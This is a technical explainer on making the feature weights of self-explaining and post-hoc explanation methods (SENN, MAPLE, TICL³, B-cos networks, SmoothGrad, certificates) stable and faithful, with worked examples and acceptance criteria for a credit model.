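If the concepts have human labels, the test can also check for contradictions. *Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth and Schwalbe, 2025) proposes searching for inputs that break a rule linking concepts and classes. For example, a model might still classify an image as a stop sign while no longer recognising it as octagonal. Counting such cases doesn't require a threshold for how much the explanation must change.

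## Ways to steady the weights without a penalty

A training penalty discourages unstable weights, but the parametrizer can still produce them. Other methods constrain the weights by fitting them to similar cases or computing them from the network's own operations. One can also leave training unchanged and average the relevance weights afterwards, or prove that a finished explanation has some useful property. Most available proofs concern the prediction but allow the relevance scores to change.

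### Fitting the weights to similar cases

MAPLE, which Gregory Plumb, Denali Molitor and Ameet Talwalkar introduced in 2018, fits a separate regression around each input, so nearly identical inputs usually get similar relevance weights. It trains a random forest, gives each training case more weight the more often the forest groups it with the input, and fits a linear model to the weighted cases. The coefficients stay constant between the forest's split points and jump at them. With 200 trees, crossing one split usually changes the input's group in only one tree, so most jumps should be small.

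Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, propose TICL³, which finds similar cases with a tabular foundation model. This is a network pretrained on many datasets that reads a labelled table and predicts new rows without further training. The method has five steps:

1. Split the training rows into five parts. The foundation model, TabICLv2, predicts each part from the labels of the other four. Store each row's predicted class probabilities and its representation, the list of numbers by which the network summarises the row.
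2. Fit one linear model, shared by all cases, to the stored probabilities.
3. For a new case, retrieve the 400 training rows with the most similar representations, and give the closest ones the most weight.
4. Fit a second linear model to the shared model's errors on those rows.
5. Add the two sets of coefficients. The resulting linear scores, clipped to between 0 and 1 and rescaled to sum to one, are the prediction.

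Both fits use the elastic net, a regression that shrinks its coefficients and sets the least useful ones to zero. Their targets are the foundation model's probabilities instead of the labels, which is how a linear formula can come close to a much more complex model.

Eisenberg and colleagues ran 386 evaluations on datasets from four benchmarks, with at most 1,600 training rows each. On average, TICL³ was 1.1 percentage points less accurate than TabICLv2, but it beat CatBoost, a widely used tree-based method, in 266 of the evaluations.

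| Benchmark | Datasets | TabICLv2 | TICL³ | CatBoost | MAPLE | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 | 69 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 84.9% | 83.0% | 76.4% |
| TabArena-Lite | 38 | 88.0% | 87.7% | 86.6% | 86.2% | 80.6% |
| TALENT | 181 | 83.0% | 81.7% | 79.9% | 79.0% | 73.8% |
| BeyondArena | 98 | 83.9% | 83.3% | 82.4% | 82.0% | 78.0% |

Almost none of the foundation model's advantage over logistic regression is lost, at least on small datasets. The theory behind the method is weaker. It limits the distance between the foundation model's probabilities and TICL³'s linear scores before clipping:

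error ≤ (L · Δ + ε) · (1 + ‖z − z̄‖ / √a)

- L is the rate at which the shared model's errors change with distance in the representation.
- Δ is the distance, in the representation, from the new case to the farthest retrieved row.
- ε allows for a mismatch, because the foundation model saw four fifths of the labels when it processed the stored rows and all of them for the new case.
- ‖z − z̄‖ is the distance from the new case's features to the weighted average of the retrieved rows' features.
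- a is the strength of the elastic net's penalty on squared coefficients, 0.0075 in the main experiments.

The first bracket limits the error from averaging the neighbours' errors, and the second allows for the extra error that fitting slopes might add. With a = 0.0075, the second bracket is 12.5 at a distance of 1. With 20 standardized features, a typical distance might be 4.5, where the second bracket is about 53. Two sets of class probabilities can differ by at most 1.41, so at that distance the bound would be informative only if the first bracket were below 0.027, and nobody knows L or ε for a real dataset.

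Even a tight bound on this error would not limit how much the weights differ between two inputs. A step in the proof, however, implies that the local coefficients have length at most s/√a, where s is the weighted standard deviation of the shared model's errors among the retrieved rows. If s is 0.1 around two inputs, the local coefficients at each have length at most 1.15, so the weights differ by at most 2.3. This limit can be computed from the data, but it doesn't shrink as the inputs move closer together, so the weights could still jump by that much between nearby inputs.

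The jumps come from changes in which training cases are retrieved. Suppose there are three training cases with x = 0, 1 and 2 and outcomes 0, 1 and 0, and the local model is the line through the two nearest cases. At x = 0.99, the line goes through the first two cases and has a slope of 1. At x = 1.01, it goes through the last two and has a slope of −1. The prediction is 0.99 at both inputs.

With 400 weighted rows, replacing one of the least similar rows has a much smaller effect. But if a small change in the input moves the representation a long way, many rows can switch at once. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that retrieval can make explanations shift substantially after a small change, and that the elastic net may select different features. A change in selected features doesn't cause a jump by itself, because the elastic net's coefficients pass through zero continuously. A simple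 way to prevent jumps when rows switch would be to let the row weights fall smoothly to zero at the edge of the neighbourhood. Datasets with 400 rows or fewer don't need this, because TICL³ uses every row.

The experiments measure stability across different real cases, not under small changes to one input. The stability measure compares each case with the three nearest of the other 49 test cases from the same dataset, and divides the difference in their rescaled contributions by their distance in the representation. TICL³ and LIME both scored 0.032, SHAP scored 0.037, and REAL-X, a network trained to select features, scored 0.004 (lower is better). Two real cases may be far apart, so the measure would not detect a jump within a tiny distance. It also compares contributions instead of weights, so it counts changes that come from the features themselves.

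Neighbourhood size serves the same purpose as penalty strength. On ten datasets, using 30 rows instead of 400 raised accuracy from 89.9% to 91.2%, but weights fitted to 30 rows should change more when one row is replaced. The shared model alone, whose weights never change, was 76.1% accurate. Stability was not compared across these settings.

The coefficients also leave out part of each feature's effect. A feature can influence which rows TICL³ retrieves and what coefficients it fits, so it can affect the prediction even when its own coefficient is zero. The intercept also changes from case to case and can absorb effects that the contributions don't show. On four simulated tasks with known relevant features, TICL³'s largest coefficients identified those features with an average F1 score of 0.54, compared with 0.49 for MAPLE. The F1 score combines the share of relevant features found with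 the share of selected features that are relevant. LIME explanations of TabICLv2, a different model, averaged 0.71, but TabICLv2 doesn't use them to make its predictions.

TICL³ is a good choice for tables with up to a few thousand rows, which would be difficult to train a parametrizer on. It needs the training rows and a foundation model at prediction time, and took about 27 milliseconds per case on a large graphics processor. A network with a training penalty is better if the training records have to stay private or the inputs are images.

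### Reading the weights off the network's arithmetic

Each layer of a dynamic linear network multiplies its input by a matrix that depends on that input, and the product of all the matrices gives the weights. The network has no separate parametrizer that could choose among equivalent sets of weights. Ji and colleagues class this design as an architectural constraint.

The two main designs build the matrices differently. In a CoDA network (short for convolutional dynamic alignment), each unit computes a weight vector from its input and limits the vector's length. In a B-cos network, each unit has a fixed direction w of length 1 and outputs

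|cos(x, w)|^(B−1) · wᵀx

where cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between the input and w. For B > 1, the unit responds less to inputs that point away from w, so training favours directions that match patterns in the data.

For example, let w = (1, 0) and B = 2. At the input (3, 4) the cosine is 0.6, so the unit's weights are (0.6, 0) and its output is 1.8. The unit actually multiplies the input by these weights, so we can't add an arbitrary perpendicular vector to them as we could in the sine example from the second section.

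The weights still differ from the slopes. Raising the second feature from 4 to 5 lowers the output from 1.80 to 1.54, although its weight is zero, because the change lowers the cosine. The gradient at (3, 4) is (0.98, −0.29), so reading the weights as the effects of small changes would be wrong for both features, and SENN's robustness loss for this unit would be 0.48.

The weights are also unique only for a given way of computing the function. In two networks that compute the same product, such as x₁x₂, the weights can divide it differently between the inputs, even though each set correctly describes its own network's computation. The architecture therefore determines which weights to report for one trained network, but another training run may produce different ones.

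This constraint does not limit how fast the weights change. In the example, the first weight is |x₁|/‖x‖. It falls from 1 at (0.01, 0) to 0 at (0, 0.01), a change of about 71 per unit of distance. For inputs of length 5, it changes by at most 0.2 per unit. In a deep network, later layers receive hidden vectors of varying length, and a small change to a short vector can alter its direction sharply. The resulting changes in the layers' matrices combine when the matrices are multiplied. A dynamic linear network therefore needs the same worst-neighbour search as a SENN, and may also need a penalty.

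A gated linear model restricts the weights more tightly. In LLSPIN, a 2022 design for biomedical tables that Eisenberg and colleagues discuss, each weight is a coefficient shared by all cases multiplied by a gate that the network computes for the current case. With gates between 0 and 1, a weight can't change sign or exceed its shared coefficient in magnitude. A feature with a shared coefficient of 0.9 can drop out of the explanation, perhaps abruptly, but its weight can't become negative. The model therefore can't represent an effect that reverses between groups.

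A dynamic linear network makes sense for a new image model when the main problem is that the weights are undetermined. If users need to know how a small change to the input would affect the output, a SENN with a robustness loss is closer to what they want.

### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad's averaging over noisy copies of the input also works for built-in weights:

θ̄(x) = average of θ(x + noise)

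In the sine example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 in each feature changes the weights at (1.0157, 1) from about (−1, 3.03) to (0.98, 1.02), while the weights at (1, 1) stay at (1.00, 1.00). The noise spans several oscillations of the sine, which cancel out.

Averaging also smooths kinks. The gradient of max(x₁, x₂) is (1, 0) at the point (1.001, 1) but jumps to (0, 1) at the nearby point (1, 1.001). With a noise level of 0.1, the averaged gradients at these points are about (0.503, 0.497) and (0.497, 0.503).

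Averaging the weights over noisy copies of the input limits how fast they can change. Myana and colleagues use the classical result that the averaged gradient is the gradient of a smoothed version of the network, and that it changes at a rate at most proportional to the network's steepest slope divided by the noise level. A short calculation extends this to any weights whose length never exceeds G. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the exact average changes by at most 0.80 · G/σ per unit of distance, because the noisy copies of two nearby inputs are distributed almost identically. For G = 3 and σ = 0.5, moving the input by 0.01 changes the averaged weights by at most 0.048. The modeller can enforce G by clipping long weight vectors, so the limit on the change in the scores is guaranteed, even for networks with kinks.

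Averaging over a finite number of noisy copies weakens the guarantee. In the max example, each copy contributes a weight of 0 or 1, so near the kink an average of 50 copies has a standard error of about 0.07. Two runs on the same input can therefore differ by more than the exact averages for two neighbouring inputs do. Reusing the same noise for every input removes this difference between runs, but the weights then change in steps of 0.02 as individual copies cross the kink.

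The averaged weights describe the model over a distance comparable to the noise. For the function x₁ + 0.01 sin(100x₂), a noise level of 0.03 reduces the weight of x₂ at x₂ = 0 from 1 to 0.01.

Averaged weights also may not add up to the prediction. The modeller can restore the exact sum by using the averaged weights θ̄(x) in the model itself. For the max function with a noise level of 0.1, this changes the prediction by at most 0.024. On a real dataset, the modeller has to check the new model's accuracy.

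Evidence from image networks is mixed. Myana and colleagues averaged integrated gradients over ten noisy copies of each image on six ImageNet networks. Averaging reduced the largest change they found in the explanation by a factor of 1.6 to 3.5, but it improved relative input stability, which divides out the scale of the scores, for only three of the six networks. More steps and copies might do better, since the averaged version used 20 integration steps per copy instead of 200, and ten copies leave a lot of sampling noise.

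Averaging suits a model that is already in use and can't be retrained. Using 50 copies multiplies the computation for each explanation by 50, whereas a training penalty adds computation only during training. For a service that explains millions of decisions, the penalty usually requires less computation overall.

### Entropy-regularized integrated gradients

Myana and colleagues also propose a post-hoc method of their own, which changes how integrated gradients divides the credit. It follows a straight path from a black image to the image in question. At each step it takes the change in the model's output and shares it among the inputs:

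share of input i = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

where gᵢ is the model's slope in input i at that point. Adding up an input's shares of all the changes gives its score, and the scores sum to the difference between the final and initial outputs. These shares are as even as possible for a given average squared slope, which is where "entropy" in the name comes from. The temperature τ controls how even they are.

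Suppose there are only two inputs, with slopes 2 and 1, and a small change to the image raises the second slope to 3. For ordinary integrated gradients, suppose also that both inputs change equally along the path. The table gives the first input's share before and after the change to the image.

| Method | Slopes 2 and 1 | Slopes 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Entropy-regularized, τ = 3 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
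| Entropy-regularized, τ = 30 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

The new formula is steadier only if τ is large compared with the squared slopes. If τ is very large, every input gets the same score, so the scores are perfectly stable but can't show which inputs matter more.

The accompanying theorem splits the change in the explanation into two parts. One comes from the change in the model's output along the path, and τ does not affect its bound. The other comes from the change in the shares, and its bound is inversely proportional to τ. The bounds depend on the network's largest slope and largest curvature, which nobody can compute exactly for a deep network, so the theorem shows the direction of τ's effect but gives no usable figure for its size. The researchers chose τ = 3 after experiments in which higher values made the explanations less informative.

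The reported improvement in stability on ImageNet averages about 55 times over the next-best method, but that average includes two measures that depend on the scale of the scores. By relative input stability, the improvement was still substantial, ranging from 1.4 times on ViT-Base to 12.7 times on DeiT3. Even this measure may favour the method, because the method's formula gives every input a positive share at every step, and adding the same positive amount to all the scores makes their relative change smaller.

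A deliberate search for harmful changes raised relative instability from 1.3 to 14.2 on EfficientNet and from 2.2 to 11.1 on MobileNetV4. Ordinary integrated gradients were still much less stable, at 65.0 and 40.6. On ResNet101 and ViT-Base, the search gave slightly lower values than random noise, which suggests it missed the worst case for those models.

Some of the stability comes from squaring the slopes, which removes their signs and gives positive and negative slopes of equal size the same share. When Myana and colleagues restored the signs, relative instability on ResNet101 rose from 1.1 to 41.6, because a slope near zero can change sign after a tiny perturbation. However, the signed version matched object outlines better.

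The method works with any differentiable model and takes about 25% longer per step than integrated gradients. It is a reasonable choice for showing which parts of an image an existing network responds to. Signed weights from a model trained for stability are more useful for a loan decision, where the applicant needs to know whether a feature counted for or against them.

### Certificates about the prediction

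Some methods come with a proof of "stability" in the other sense from the third section, where an explanation is a set of features. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, keep the chosen patches of an image, such as the quarter with the highest SHAP scores, set the rest to zero and record the predicted class. The explanation is incrementally stable with radius r if restoring any r or fewer of the missing patches leaves that class unchanged. It is decrementally stable if removing any r or fewer patches outside the explanation from the full image leaves the full image's class unchanged.

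Checking every combination is impossible for an ordinary network, so they smooth the classifier. Their method keeps each feature with probability p, sets it to zero otherwise, and averages the class probabilities over many such random masks. Restoring one feature makes a difference only in the fraction p of masks that keep it. In those masks a class probability can change by at most 1, so the average changes by at most p. The class therefore cannot change within the radius

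r = (highest class probability − second highest) / 2p

where both probabilities come from the smoothed model on the masked image. For p = 1/4 and probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, r is 1.4, which covers one extra patch. Even a perfectly confident model reaches only r = 2, and with p above 1/2 no guarantee is possible. Lowering p enlarges the radius, but the model then sees less of each image and loses accuracy, especially if it is a convolutional network.

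Xue and colleagues generate the masks from a single random number in a way that allows only 64 masks. Running the classifier on all 64 gives the exact average, so the guarantee has no sampling error. In their tests, an attack often failed to change the class even after altering up to half of the input, so the proven radius is probably much smaller than the true one.

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* describes a certificate that doesn't need smoothing. It estimates the stability rate by testing random additions of up to r features. This rate is the share of all such additions that leave the class unchanged. Estimating it to within 0.1 with 90% confidence takes 150 trials, regardless of the number of features. If the class doesn't change in any of 59 trials, then with 95% confidence at most 5% of all such additions would change it.

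In the image experiments, an explanation left out 147 of 196 patches, and there are about 530,000 ways to restore up to three of them. A certificate at the 5% level still allows more than 26,000 of these to change the class. This certificate is suitable for ordinary variation. The smoothing certificate also covers the worst case, but only for a few patches and only for the smoothed model. Mild smoothing, which keeps at least half the features, often raised the stability rate with little loss of accuracy.

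Both certificates fix the input and vary the set of visible features, so neither limits how the explanation changes when the input does. In the sine example, let the model answer "yes" if x₁ + x₂ is above 0.5, and let the explanation be the feature with the largest absolute weight. At (1.0157, 1) the weights are about (−1, 3.03), so the explanation is x₂. At (0.9843, 1) they are about (3, −0.97), so it is x₁. Either feature alone gives "yes", and so do both together. Both explanations are therefore perfectly stable in the certified sense, even though changing x₁ by about 0.03 switched the explanation from one feature to the other. An explanation that lists every feature would also pass, because there are no more features to add.

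These certificates are better than a training penalty when users see a short list of features and need to know whether the omitted ones could overturn the decision. For example, a doctor shown a few regions of an X-ray might ask whether the rest of the image could change the result. The certificates don't help if similar patients should get similar reasons. In that case, the modeller has to limit how much the weights themselves change.

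## Checking that stable weights are also faithful

The easiest way to make an explanation stable is to make it constant. In a SENN without an offset, constant weights are still informative, because the model is linear in its concepts and the weights describe it completely. They become uninformative when something other than the weights can determine the prediction. TICL³ has a faster variant that blends linear models fitted in advance, and Eisenberg and colleagues report that its coefficients for the predicted class are all zero in 73.3% of simulated cases and 43.8% of real ones. The predictions for these cases still vary because the intercepts and the blend of models change, but a stability test comparing two such cases would find no change in the explanation.

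### Whether an explanation should be steadier than its model

Suppose a credit model adds 2 points to the risk score once debt passes 60% of income. Two applicants at 59.9% and 60.1% get clearly different scores, and an explanation that hid the difference would mislead them both. Sengupta and colleagues call an explanation locally faithful if it changes by at least some fixed multiple of the change in the model's output. They prove that where the output jumps, such an explanation must also jump, so it cannot be stable there.

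Their definition suits contributions better than weights. The model f(x) = 3x₁ has a constant weight of 3, which describes it perfectly but fails the definition because the weight stays the same when the output changes. Contributions that add up to the score always meet the definition. With three features, for example, if the score changes by 2, the contributions must change by at least 2/√3, or about 1.15.

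If the concepts are the raw features and the offset is fixed, the weights cannot stay constant at a jump either. The features barely change there, so the jump must come from the weights, which have to change by at least 2 divided by the length of x. For the credit applicant from the first section, whose feature vector has length 4.5, that minimum is 0.44. The constraint no longer applies if the offset is computed for each input, because the offset can then account for the whole jump.

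Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola require the explanation itself to be stable. They object that popular methods give unstable explanations even for stable models. Subhash and colleagues argue that stability matters in practice because people assume an explanation also applies to cases that look similar, and may act on it wrongly if it does not.

The opposing view is that an explanation should be only as stable as the model allows. Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that the robustness of a model determines the robustness of its explanations, so a robust model gets robust explanations without smoothing. For other models, combining the model with a smoothing kernel makes the explanations strictly more robust but can make them less faithful. They prove this trade-off for SmoothGrad and support their theory with experiments on six explanation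 methods and four network architectures.

For a SENN, much of the disagreement disappears because training shapes the explanation and the model together. The robustness loss pushes the model towards a function whose correct explanation is stable, which lowers accuracy instead of faithfulness. If the real risk of default rises sharply at 60% debt, a model that changes gradually will misjudge applicants on both sides of that line. A modeller who instead smooths the explanation after training keeps the accurate predictions but tells those applicants less about how the model reached its decisions.

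### What smoothing does to faithfulness

Studies seem to disagree about whether smoothing makes explanations more faithful. Ye and Farnia (2024) find in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* that averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image makes explanations more stable but less faithful. Yeh and colleagues find that modest averaging improves both properties. On MNIST, it lowered the gradient's max-sensitivity, a measure of instability, from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity, a measure of unfaithfulness, from 4.12 to 1.84. The gains were less consistent on larger images. For gradient × input on CIFAR-10, infidelity fell from 15.99 to 13.94, but max-sensitivity stayed at 1.15.

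The two papers measure faithfulness differently. Ye and Farnia measure the distance between the averaged map and the original gradient, so any averaging that alters the map counts as a loss of faithfulness. Yeh and colleagues change the input substantially and check whether the explanation predicts the change in the output. An averaged gradient can therefore score worse on the first measure and better on the second.

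For example, the function x₁ + 0.01 sin(100x₂) has a slope of 1 in x₂ at x₂ = 0, but averaging the slope with a noise level of 0.03 reduces it to 0.011.

| Change in x₂ | Actual change in the prediction | Predicted by the gradient | Predicted by the averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.00001 |
| 0.1 | −0.0054 | 0.1000 | 0.0011 |

The gradient correctly predicts the effect of the tiny change, which the averaged gradient misses. For the larger change, the gradient is badly wrong and the averaged gradient comes much closer. Which is more faithful therefore depends on the size of the change the user has in mind.

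Ye and Farnia also use "stability" differently, to mean how little the explanation of one image changes when the network trains on different data, such as two separate parts of ImageNet. Their upper bound on the loss of fidelity grows in proportion to the noise level, but the actual loss can be smaller. A linear model, for example, loses no fidelity at any noise level. The evidence that smoothing usually reduces fidelity therefore comes more from their experiments than from the bound. They recommend prioritizing fidelity when debugging a misclassification and stability when using a network to study the phenomenon behind the data.

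Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, describe post-hoc smoothing as explaining a substitute model. They measure the fine-grained detail in each model's explanation map and call the difference between the original and the substitute the "explanation gap". This gap can miss serious disagreements between the maps, because moving all the importance to another part of the image leaves the amount of detail unchanged. They instead train the network with a smoothed ReLU from the start. On Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two versions of Imagenette, smoother activations gave plain gradients with less fine-grained detail on average, over ten random starts each. Those gradients come from the network that makes the predictions, so no substitute is involved. This fits Tan and Tian's argument that researchers should look to the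 model for stable explanations.

### SENN's deletion test

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola test faithfulness by removing one feature or concept at a time. For a SENN, the test has four steps:

1. Compute the weights and the probability of the predicted class.
2. Set one weight to zero, leave everything else alone, and record the drop in that probability.
3. Repeat this for every feature or concept.
4. Compute the correlation between the drops and the weights.

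A high correlation is supposed to mean that the features with large weights really matter. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used the test to compare SENN with LIME and SHAP on several UCI datasets, and tested SENN alone on MNIST with learned concepts. They plot the correlations without giving numbers in the text, and conclude that SENN does better on their measures overall.

The test is partly circular because deleting a term from a sum lowers the sum by the value of that term. For the credit applicant, the contributions are −0.8, 1.5 and 1.8, so deleting each one alone lowers the score by the same amount (deleting the −0.8 raises it by 0.8). The correlation between contributions and drops in the score is therefore 1, and it would be 1 for any other weights too. Converting the score to a probability lowers the correlation only to 0.995.

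Using weights instead of contributions makes the result less predictable but no more useful. The applicant's weights of −0.2, 3.0 and 0.9 have a correlation of 0.69 with the drops in the score. This correlation is below 1 only because the features have different values, so it doesn't measure whether the weights are right.

With several classes, the test also measures whether a concept affects the choice between them, which its weight for the predicted class alone does not show. Setting the concept's weights to zero changes every class's score, but if those weights are equal, the probabilities stay the same, even when the weights are large.

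A plainly wrong explanation can also pass the deletion test. In the sine example from the second section, the model always predicts x₁ + x₂, but its weights at (1.0157, 1) are about (−1, 3.03). Deleting the first term raises the score by 1.02, as the negative weight implies, but setting the input x₁ itself to zero lowers the prediction by 1.02.

The test also misses features that act by changing the weights of other features. In the model x₁x₂ with weights (x₂, 0), deleting the second term, 0·x₂, has no effect, but at the input (3, 2), setting x₂ itself to zero changes the prediction from 6 to 0. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in TICL³'s coefficients.

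The TICL³ paper's deletion test avoids the circularity because it changes the input. It replaces features with their training-set averages, starting with those that most support the prediction, and checks how consistently the probability falls. On ten datasets, TICL³ scored 0.470, compared with 0.449 for LIME and 0.384 for SHAP, where 1 is a perfectly steady fall. However, the score doesn't measure how far the probability falls. In a comparison of TICL³'s components, the shared linear model alone scored higher than the full model (0.610 compared with 0.530), although it was 14 percentage points less accurate.

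### Changing the input and predicting the result

A better check changes the input, runs the whole model again, and compares the actual change with the one the explanation predicts. If x′ is the altered input, the weights at x predict a change of

θ(x)ᵀ(h(x′) − h(x))

and the actual change is f(x′) − f(x). The infidelity of Yeh and colleagues is the average squared difference between such predicted and actual changes. For the credit applicant, a third missed payment should add 0.9 to the score according to its weight, but it adds 0.7.

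The function x₁x₂ at (3, 2) shows how the choice of input changes affects whether an explanation is judged faithful. Three possible explanations are the weights from the deletion example, an even split of the credit, and the gradient, which needs an offset of −6 to give the correct prediction.

| Change to the input | Actual change | Weights (2, 0) | Even split (1, 1.5) | Gradient (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
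| Raise x₁ by 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Raise x₂ by 0.1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Set x₂ to 0 | −6 | 0 | −3 | −6 |
| Set both to 0 | −6 | −6 | −6 | −12 |

The gradient correctly predicts every change to a single feature, but counts the interaction twice when both features go to zero. The other two explanations predict the joint change correctly but get changes to x₂ wrong. No fixed weights predict all four changes, so the modeller has to decide which changes matter. For a bank, the important ones might be those customers ask about, such as paying off part of a debt or missing another payment.

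The error should also be scaled by dividing its typical size (the square root of the average square) by the typical size of the actual change. The result is 0 for perfect predictions and 1 for an explanation whose weights are all zero. For the applicant's extra missed payment alone, it is 0.2/0.7, or 0.29. Without this division, a model whose output barely changes would appear to have faithful weights.

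There is some evidence that this kind of check identifies explanations that help people. Yeh and colleagues trained two classifiers on pictures of birds and frogs, each with a caption beside it. One classifier relied only on the picture and the other only on the caption. Sixteen people then looked at explanations and had to work out which of the two the model was using.

| Explanation | Infidelity | Correct answers |
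|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| Averaged gradient | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Explanation chosen to minimise infidelity | 0.00 | 88% |

The first three did little or no better than guessing. But the comparison favours the last one, because its infidelity was defined by removing the left or right half of the image, which is what the participants had to judge. The study supports choosing test changes that match the user's question, but it doesn't show that low infidelity helps with other questions.

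### Two defendants who differ in one variable

In the SENN paper's COMPAS example, the robustness loss made the explanations more consistent for two people who differ only in the variable that marks a person as African American. This consistency is not a sign that the model treats the two people alike.

The numbers below are invented. Both people have a value of 0.4 for prior offences, on a scale from 0 to 1, and both are under 25.

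| Model | Race variable | Weight of prior offences | Weight of being under 25 | Weight of race | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the loss | 0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Without the loss | 1 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| With the loss | 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| With the loss | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

In both models, changing the race variable raises the score by 0.5. The model without the loss gives race a weight of only 0.1, and the remaining 0.4 comes from weighing prior offences more heavily for the African American defendant. Someone who saw only one of the two explanations would conclude that race hardly mattered. In the model with the loss, the two explanations match exactly and the race weight shows the whole effect.

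The difference between the two scores is the race weight of the person coded 1, plus the change in each other weight multiplied by that feature's value. If the other weights agree, only the race weight remains, so the direct effect of the race variable is easy to read for this pair, but it can be any size. The person coded 0 still wouldn't see this effect in a display of contributions, because their race contribution is zero whatever the weight.

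If the explanations agree and the race weight is also zero, changing the race variable has no effect on the score for this pair. The model may still use race indirectly through correlated features such as prior offences, which partly reflect where the police make arrests. As Sarpong and Commey warn, importance scores do not generally measure what would happen if someone intervened on a feature in the real world. A result for one pair is also weak evidence about other people.

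Enforcing this agreement may even make the model less accurate. If prior offences predict the COMPAS score differently for the two groups, a strong penalty suppresses that difference, and the model fits at least one group less well. The explanations also describe only the SENN, which learned to reproduce the COMPAS scores but may compute them differently from COMPAS.

To examine the direct effect, a modeller should change the race variable for everyone in the test set and compare each change in score with the race weight. To look for indirect effects, they should compare scores and errors between groups, and test whether the remaining features can predict race. Subhash and colleagues add that explanations can be more faithful for some groups than others, so the modeller should also calculate the error of the predicted changes separately for each group.

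### A misleading cue in handwritten digits

A model can also get the right answers by relying on something irrelevant. In *Evaluating Explainable AI. A Comparative Study of SENN, IG, and LIME*, a 2024–25 student project at the University of Trento, Gandini and Genoni tested SENN on MNIST and on a confounded version of it. In a confounded dataset, an irrelevant cue is correlated with the correct answer. Test accuracy was 98.9% on the ordinary digits and 34% on the confounded ones. LIME and integrated gradients revealed that the model relied on the cue, but the students judged that SENN's own explanations were not meaningful.

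This is limited evidence, because the comparison was mainly qualitative and the two projects are not fully independent, since Gandini and Genoni built on the Amsterdam students' code. Both groups found SENN's explanations hard to interpret. The result also does not show that the weights were wrong. If a learned concept mixes the cue with parts of the digit, a reader can't tell from a correct weight on that concept that the cue matters.

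Stable weights do not rule out this problem, because a model that relies entirely on the cue can give it the same large weight every time. High accuracy does not rule it out either if the test data contain the same cue. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) describes a reliable and a compromised model with identical coverage, accuracy and calibration. Only a check on the explanations, or the drop in accuracy after deployment, distinguished them.

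An explanation that looks sensible may not show what the model relies on. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) examines training methods that use explanations to steer a model away from shortcuts. In its controlled tests, models that relied less on the shortcut did not necessarily have more plausible explanations, or vice versa. The direct test is to remove or swap the suspected cue and see whether the prediction changes.

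### Acceptance criteria

Accuracy, stability and faithfulness should each have their own limit, because in a combined score a high value on one can offset a low value on another. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) measures robustness and fidelity separately but then combines them in a weighted sum, the "Trust Score". With equal weights, a robustness of 1 and a fidelity of 0.4 give 0.7, the same as 0.7 on both. The paper's robustness formula also gives a perfect 1 to an explanation that is all zeros before and after a disturbance. To avoid dividing by zero, the formula adds a tiny constant to every importance score, which turns both lists of zeros into the same uniform list.

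For the credit model, the bank might set these limits before looking at any results:

- accuracy of at least 81.6%, which is 0.5 percentage points below the best setting,
- a change in the weights of at most 25% of their length for the applicant at the 95th percentile, and
- an error of at most 0.3 for the predicted effects of the changes that customers ask about.

The table shows their results for four models from the section on tuning and a fifth with an offset computed for each applicant. All the numbers are invented.

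| Model | Accuracy | Change in weights | Error of predicted changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENN, λ = 0 | 81.9% | 85% | 0.70 | Unstable and unfaithful |
| SENN, λ = 0.01 | 81.8% | 20% | 0.22 | Accepted |
| SENN, λ = 1 | 78.9% | 2% | 0.04 | Too inaccurate |
| Logistic regression | 78.5% | 0% | 0 | Too inaccurate |
| Tiny constant weights, flexible offset | 82.0% | 0% | 0.98 | Unfaithful |

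The last model would be the best choice if only accuracy and stability mattered. Logistic regression is less accurate, but its explanations are perfect, so it may still be the right choice if the bank can accept the lower accuracy.

A model with learned concepts can meet all three limits and still explain nothing, as when each concept is just the score of one class. The modeller therefore also needs to test whether people understand the concepts, for example by showing them the sample images for a concept and asking them to estimate its value in new images. The stability limit should cover the concepts and contributions as well as the weights.

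When a model fails, the combination of results suggests what to do. If the weights are stable but the prediction error is large, the offset may account for too much of the output, or training may have left the weights undetermined. A flexible offset needs its own penalty, while a stronger robustness loss can help with undetermined weights. If the weights are unstable but the error is small, the model itself changes quickly, as it would at the 60% debt line. The bank should then check whether applicants on either side of the line default at different rates. If they do, it should keep the threshold and state it in the explanation. If they don't, a smoother model will give steadier reasons without losing accuracy.
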